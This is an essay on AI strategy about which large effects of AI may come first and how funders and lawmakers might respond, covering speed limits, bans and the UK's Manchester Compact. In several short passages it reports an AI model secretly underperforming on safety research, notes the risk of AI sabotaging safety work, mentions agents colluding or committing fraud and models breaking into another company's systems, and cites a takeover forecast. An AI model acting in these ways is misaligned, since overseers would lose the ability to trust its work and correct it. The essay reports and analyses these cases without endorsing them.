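Falling costs could spread these changes even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone, in every field where the ability is useful, could then afford what only a large company or a government can afford at first.

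Shared models also make the order easier to predict. If general models improve more slowly than expected, research, office work and hacking are all delayed, and their order may stay the same. In the earlier example, with six independent dates, AI research came first 37% of the time. If three quarters of the variance in each date comes from a cause that all six share, the chance rises to about 61%. When AI becomes capable of several things at about the same time, the one with the shortest delay will usually have its effect first, which again favours security and AI research.

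However, companies can choose what their models get good at. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Other work matters to them mainly as a way to earn or raise money. Paleka therefore expects AI research to become automated fairly steadily, while models spend a year or two performing far below their potential in other fields. Once companies no longer gain much by concentrating on research, they can turn to those fields and automate them quickly. Teachers and novelists would then face more sudden change than programmers have.

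Whether this happens depends on how widely training on one task carries over to others. Between about 2019 and 2023, companies trained models on huge amounts of internet text, and the models improved at almost everything. Since then, Paleka argues, more of the progress has come from carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so companies have more control over what improves. If training on code also makes a model a much better accountant, accounting won't lag far behind coding.

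The events of 2026 only partly fit Paleka's view. AI has advanced faster in programming than in most office work. But AI companies also put a lot of effort into mathematics and robots, and they need paying customers in other industries to cover their enormous costs. Even a sudden jump in ability would take time to have an effect. If AI became an excellent teacher in 2029, schools would still need years to decide whether and how to use it.

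### Which measure to use

Economic output is the easiest measure of transformation to find, but it may be a poor guide to when action is still possible. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He focused mainly on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That loss would probably be gradual, and the point of no return could come years before economic growth speeds up.

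Economic growth and the point of no return may follow from different advances in AI, and after different delays. To raise world output noticeably, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to build new products and factories. An AI that costs $1 million a day would be too expensive for this, but a political faction might still pay that much for an unbeatable strategist. Governments could also keep their best AI secret during a cold war and off the market. AI propaganda could make it much harder for people to agree on anything, including what to do about AI, without raising output.

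Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not clearly begin to accelerate until much later. Anyone relying on growth statistics to detect this shift in power would have noticed it only after much of the conquest was over.

Christiano objected in the comments that growth was already unusually fast by then. Britain's population, a rough guide to output before the industrial revolution, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought, but he had never claimed that the point of no return must come first. His argument doesn't depend on the example, because anyone who expects growth and the loss of control to arrive together still has to explain why two different processes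 would take the same amount of time.

Kokotajlo suggested looking at five conditions instead of output in the period before the point of no return: whether small failures give warning of large ones, how varied the AI systems are, how aware people are of the risks, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. By these standards, which growth figures don't measure, 2026 looks like a fairly slow takeoff. OpenAI's models had accidentally broken into another company's systems, several companies were close together, and politicians were publicly worried.

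Different measures produce different leaders:

| Measure | Leading candidate in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Economic output | Ordinary work, though its effect is still small |
| Number of people reached | Belief and decisions |
| Lasting change within one field | Mathematics |
| Urgent action by states and companies | Computer security |
| Results on the battlefield | Armed forces |
| Effect on the speed of later AI | AI research |

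Output is a good measure for designing unemployment insurance or forecasting tax revenue. For strategy, the best measure is probably how much a change affects people's ability to influence later changes, because a warning is useful only while people can still act on it. This is harder to measure, but other indicators can partly substitute for it. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in AI capabilities. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Control over the best models and governments' dependence on them would also be worth tracking.

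By that measure, the most likely order for the first large effects is:

1. AI research. It has the shortest path from ability to effect among the changes that speed up all the others, and it may already be under way at one company.
2. Computer security. The ability already exists, but defenders have absorbed the shock so far. A broken cipher could move it to first place.
3. Belief and decisions. The owner of a popular chatbot would not have to wait for adoption.
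4. Armed forces and state power. Software can spread quickly, but replacing soldiers and officials takes much longer.
5. Ordinary work. It will probably affect more lives than anything above it, but more slowly.
6. Science outside mathematics. Most discoveries need trials or factories first.

AI research is the most likely candidate to come first, but it may not be more likely than the other five combined. The ranking of second and third is close to a guess. A delay higher up the list would change the position of ordinary work the most. If a shortage of chips or of good research judgment held back automated research for several years, offices would have time to adapt, and people would face the later changes with different jobs, different governments and much more experience of AI.

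## How the expected order changes decisions made now

AI research is the most likely of the six candidates to come first, but the other five combined may be just as likely. Anyone deciding this year what to fund, study or legislate therefore has to act without knowing the order. This uncertainty matters if different orders call for different preparations. Forethought thinks they do, and it gives different priorities for each of its three paths.

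### Priorities on each path

On the silent path, institutions have hardly changed and people have little time to study the dangers themselves. Forethought therefore considers it especially important to prepare to automate safety research. It may also be worth preparing for a coordinated slowdown, which would lengthen the critical period. Most other problems can wait, provided the first superintelligent systems are safe, since safe superintelligence could help with them later.

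AI companies already say they will automate safety research. Cotra examined their plan in an interview recorded in October 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy...* (2026). Under the plan, once AI can automate AI research, a company would move much of its AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe, and some to defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Cotra doesn't dismiss using AI to make AI safe as circular, because people have often used a technology to solve the problems it created. For example, police use cars to catch criminals who use them.

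But she thought there might be only about twelve months between automated AI research and a superintelligence that nobody could control, and she saw several ways to waste them. Competition might stop companies from moving the labour, and none had committed to a specific share. AI might be good at AI research but bad at safety research. An AI with hostile goals would also have a reason to do the safety work badly. OpenAI has already reported a similar problem, though with no sign of a hostile plan, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

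Researchers could start preparing by looking for safety questions whose answers a computer can check, since AI has improved fastest at that kind of work. Companies could also decide now what share of their AI labour will go to safety, before a rival's progress makes the decision harder.

On the turbocharged path, AI is a major political issue by the time AGI arrives, though it is hard to predict which part of it will worry voters most. Forethought thinks plans that need serious political will could then become realistic. Knowing how to use huge amounts of AI labour well would matter a great deal. Governments might fall behind private groups or stop acting for their citizens, so Forethought wants contingency plans for both. It also wants technical and legal rules for AI agents of roughly human ability.

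Suppose a small firm's AI agent orders a year's supply of steel from another company's agent at twice the market price. Such rules would settle whether the contract binds the firm, who pays for the mistake, and how each side can check whom the other's agent is acting for. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter feared that most trade could move to deals between agents, which people would no longer oversee or benefit from. The agents might also collude or commit fraud that courts could not easily punish.

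Forethought thinks this path could leave society richer, more experienced with AI and more willing to pay for safety. It could also leave many people unemployed while small groups make the important decisions in private. The rules and checks on power are meant to make the better outcome more likely.

If the epistemic changes come first, large groups may be able to deliberate and coordinate in ways that are impossible today. Forethought would prepare plans that need such coordination, and give less support to plans that depend on how people reach collective decisions now. For example, a five-year programme to help a parliament understand expert testimony might finish just as AI took over that job. Forethought would also study how AI assistants could mislead people, and look for ways to measure how trustworthy they are.

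These priorities overlap but sometimes conflict. Someone drafting an emergency treaty for the silent path should write it for today's diplomats and procedures. On the epistemic path, much of that draft would be out of date before anyone needed it.

### Why early changes might deserve more work

Forethought gives three reasons to work on the first changes. One is comparative advantage. People in 2030 can work on whatever happens after 2030, but they can't improve what happened in 2027. More people will probably be paying attention to AI by 2030, so more people will work on the later changes.

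AI labour may also greatly exceed the work people do now on later problems. Suppose 1,000 people spend ten years on a problem that becomes urgent in 2036. If a million equally able AI researchers exist by then, they can do the same 10,000 person-years of work in less than four days, so the human effort will have saved only that much time.

Finally, early changes are easier to predict. Lawyers writing rules for next year's shopping agents can test today's agents and see how they fail, but they would have to guess what there will be to regulate in an economy run by superintelligence.

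Forethought doesn't conclude that everyone should work on whatever comes first. The earliest change may be too small to be worth much effort, and preparations for some later problems need to start early. Cotra's examples include building vaccine factories, stockpiling protective equipment and setting up systems to detect new diseases. Ideas can also take years to spread, such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI and redirect computing power to solving problems. She worries that red tape will leave regulators with much slower tools than the companies they regulate.

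The swamping argument is weak for all of these. A million AI researchers might design a vaccine factory in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it. The argument also assumes that people can trust the AI researchers, so work on how to check them has to start before they arrive. The argument is much stronger for self-contained technical problems whose answers are easy to verify.

The argument from comparative advantage is also conditional, because an improvement made in 2027 helps with later changes only if it lasts. A well-designed agency could shape how a country handles AI for decades, or an intelligence explosion could make the agency irrelevant within a year.

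### Preparing only for AGI

Some planners think AGI matters so much that earlier changes are a distraction. Forethought identifies two beliefs that could justify this view. One is that progress will be too fast, or too sudden, for weaker AI to change much first. The other is that work has more *leverage* on the silent path, meaning that a given amount of it does more good there than elsewhere.

Forethought rejected the first belief in 2025, partly because technologies rarely jump far ahead of their past trends. It also suspected that recursive self-improvement would be more continuous than some stories imply. Since then, AI has transformed mathematics and forced changes in computer security, which counts against the idea that nothing much happens before AGI. But there may be less time than Forethought assumed. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that large effects would come before AGI. *Quickly,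 There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now predicts very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. If he is right, a programme that would improve government by 2030 is close to useless. But this is one forecast, and acting on it alone would mean giving up on work that would help if there is more time.

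The leverage argument can hold even if the silent path is unlikely. On that path, few other people would be working on the dangers, the stakes would be enormous, and the world would resemble today's enough to plan for. One extra researcher might matter more there than in a world where AI already dominated politics.

Forethought accepts that neglect makes work on the silent path more valuable, but thinks other paths offer extra leverage too. It also finds many of the proposed preparations for the silent path underwhelming, though it admits this is a subjective judgement. The silent path has since become less neglected. By November 2026, a British prime minister and several members of Congress were publicly worried about recursive self-improvement. Their attention does not by itself produce good safety research, so technical work may still be neglected.

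Some measures look useful whichever type of transformative AI comes first, such as protecting models from theft and the reporting that Cotra wants from AI companies. Companies would publish their best internal test scores at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a product launch, and would disclose how many code changes AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed. But a few measures that always help are not enough to make one whole programme the best on every path, so they don't justify planning only for AGI.

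### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three programmes and scores how much good each would do on each path. The numbers here are invented.

| Programme | Silent path | Turbocharged economy | Epistemics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating safety research | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Rules for AI agents and checks on power | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Trustworthy knowledge tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The foundation thinks the silent path has a probability of 0.40, the turbocharged economy 0.35 and epistemics first 0.25. It multiplies each score by the probability of its path and adds up the results:

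- Safety research: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.4
- Rules and checks: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.95
- Knowledge tools: 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.45

Safety research has the highest expected value, at 6.40. If the foundation could learn the true path before choosing, it would pick the best programme for that path and expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.65. Knowing the path would therefore add 3.25, an increase of about half. Even a study that revealed only whether the path was silent would add 1.85.

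Preparing for the most likely path can be a mistake. Suppose the foundation now changes its probabilities to 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. Safety research falls to 5.2, rules and checks rise to 5.85, and knowledge tools score highest at 6.35. The turbocharged economy is now the most likely path, yet the programme designed for it comes second, because knowledge tools score 6 points higher than rules and checks on the epistemic path and only 4 points lower on the economic one.

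The scores reflect leverage. With the second set of probabilities, safety research would again be the best choice if it scored 16 instead of 10 on the silent path. So someone could reasonably prepare for a path with only a one-in-five chance, but they would need a reason to think their work there was worth that much more.

Learning the path would be worth nothing if the same programme scored highest on every path, because the best choice would never change. People who say the best actions don't depend on the order are assuming this. In the table, no programme scores highest on every path, although safety research has the best worst case, never scoring below 4.

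The example also exaggerates how sharply a foundation should switch. In most programmes, each extra dollar does less good than the one before, so it usually makes sense to fund several. If each programme's benefit grows with the square root of its budget, the best share for safety research is about 43% under the first set of probabilities and 27% under the second. A single researcher can't split their career as precisely as a foundation can split its budget, and being unusually good at one kind of work may matter more than a modest change in the probabilities.

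### Trying to change the order

Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order as well as predict it. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and would like useful tools for coordination and safety work to exist before superintelligence. Funders could invest in those tools, help people adopt them, or slow the adoption of other uses. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to different uses of AI.

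Speeding up a helpful technology may also speed up a dangerous one, a problem Bostrom warned about as technology coupling. Suppose, with invented dates, that automated AI research is due in January 2029 and good coordination tools in January 2030. A large programme brings the tools forward by eighteen months, to July 2028. Its engineers also make AI better at long projects in general, which brings automated AI research forward by four months, to September 2028. The order has changed as the funder hoped, and the tools now arrive two months before automated research instead of a year after it. But everyone working on other protections has lost four months, and governments have only two months to learn to use the tools before automated research arrives.

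The size of this side effect depends on what the programme does. Building tools on today's models, connecting them to public records and training officials to use them should do little to speed up AI research. The programme would also bring AI companies little money, since spending $50 million a year on Anthropic's models would add less than 0.1% to the company's revenue. Training a more capable general model to run better negotiations is far riskier, because the same model may also be better at AI research.

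AI companies face this problem on a much larger scale. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it is in the lead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

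Slowing the dangerous technology avoids the side effect, but few people can do it. For example, a foundation can pay for a fact-checking tool, but only a handful of companies and governments can delay automated AI research. Several of them proposed such a delay in autumn 2026.

### A speed limit on AI research

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation built on five principles. Each company would have to assess the risks of new models, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. To control the pace of development, the government could block dangerous training or releases, and a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

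The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Doctors, programmers and safety researchers could still use the new model in the meantime. The rule is a direct attempt to change the order, since AI research would be the last field to benefit from each new model. Supporters are betting that AI research would otherwise come first, and that the other uses will help society prepare.

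Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the training delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

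In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures. The longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

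These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The actual rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Regulators would also have to distinguish capabilities research from ordinary programming. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, and he doesn't want to ban that.

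Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. If rivals are about half a year behind, as open models were in security work, a delay of two to five months would not use up the lead, but a delay of several years would. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI could do so much good.

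The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85. If a runaway process took six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, as he supposes it might, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its previous model during each wait.

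Other critics doubt that Amodei should design the rules. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the law, but it doesn't show that a waiting period would fail.

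A more practical difficulty, according to Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is that nobody has settled how pacing would work. Pacing means choosing the speed of progress based on how well institutions are coping, rather than stopping it, as a pause would. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and politicians will use bad methods if nobody has worked out good ones by then.

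### Bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their September bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance in the current Congress.

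A general pause would hold back those of the six candidates that need better models, especially automated AI research, but existing models would keep spreading through offices, armies and daily life. Supporters are therefore assuming, whether or not they say so, that several more years with today's AI would leave the world better prepared for more advanced AI. A pause would also delay better tools for safety research and medicine.

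The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. It includes AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many fields, which sounds more like AGI. OpenAI has already announced the AGI era, so its publicity might place its models under the ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) likewise objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban that binds only one country.

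A narrower option is to ban only recursive self-improvement. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill with a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November, Casar also called such a ban a priority for the next Congress.

A ban on using AI to improve AI would move AI research later in the expected order without restricting other uses of AI, so it fits the evidence on timing better than a general pause does, but it is harder to define. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a literal ban would stop work that companies do every day. A weaker ban, covering only AI that builds its successor without people, would permit almost everything before that last step, and by then AI might have done nearly all the research the ban was meant to slow.

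### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get many countries to agree before anyone reaches that step. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon develop with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.

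Burnham hopes to agree the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20. The summit is in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Waiting until then means betting that AI research won't get out of control within a year. If METR's trend continued, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold before the summit, and the summit could be too late if Christiano's forecast is right. Barker thinks the timetable could change dramatically. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These could give companies something to follow sooner.

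The guardrails also depend on methods that don't yet exist. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Inspectors could check whether a company reports incidents and tests its models, but they could not certify that a very capable model would stay under control. A promise that humans will always keep control is therefore, for now, partly a promise to do more research. The compact also doesn't say how much of AI development a company may automate, which Amodei's waiting period and the American bans try to limit.

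Burnham's announcement offers some evidence that early changes affect what governments will do later. It followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, and he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. Britain's budget put another £500 million towards testing AI and strengthening cyber defences. The institute's letter was probably a more direct reason for his warning about self-improving AI. But an attack on a department that millions of people depend on makes it much easier to ask voters and other governments to act on a danger they haven't seen yet.
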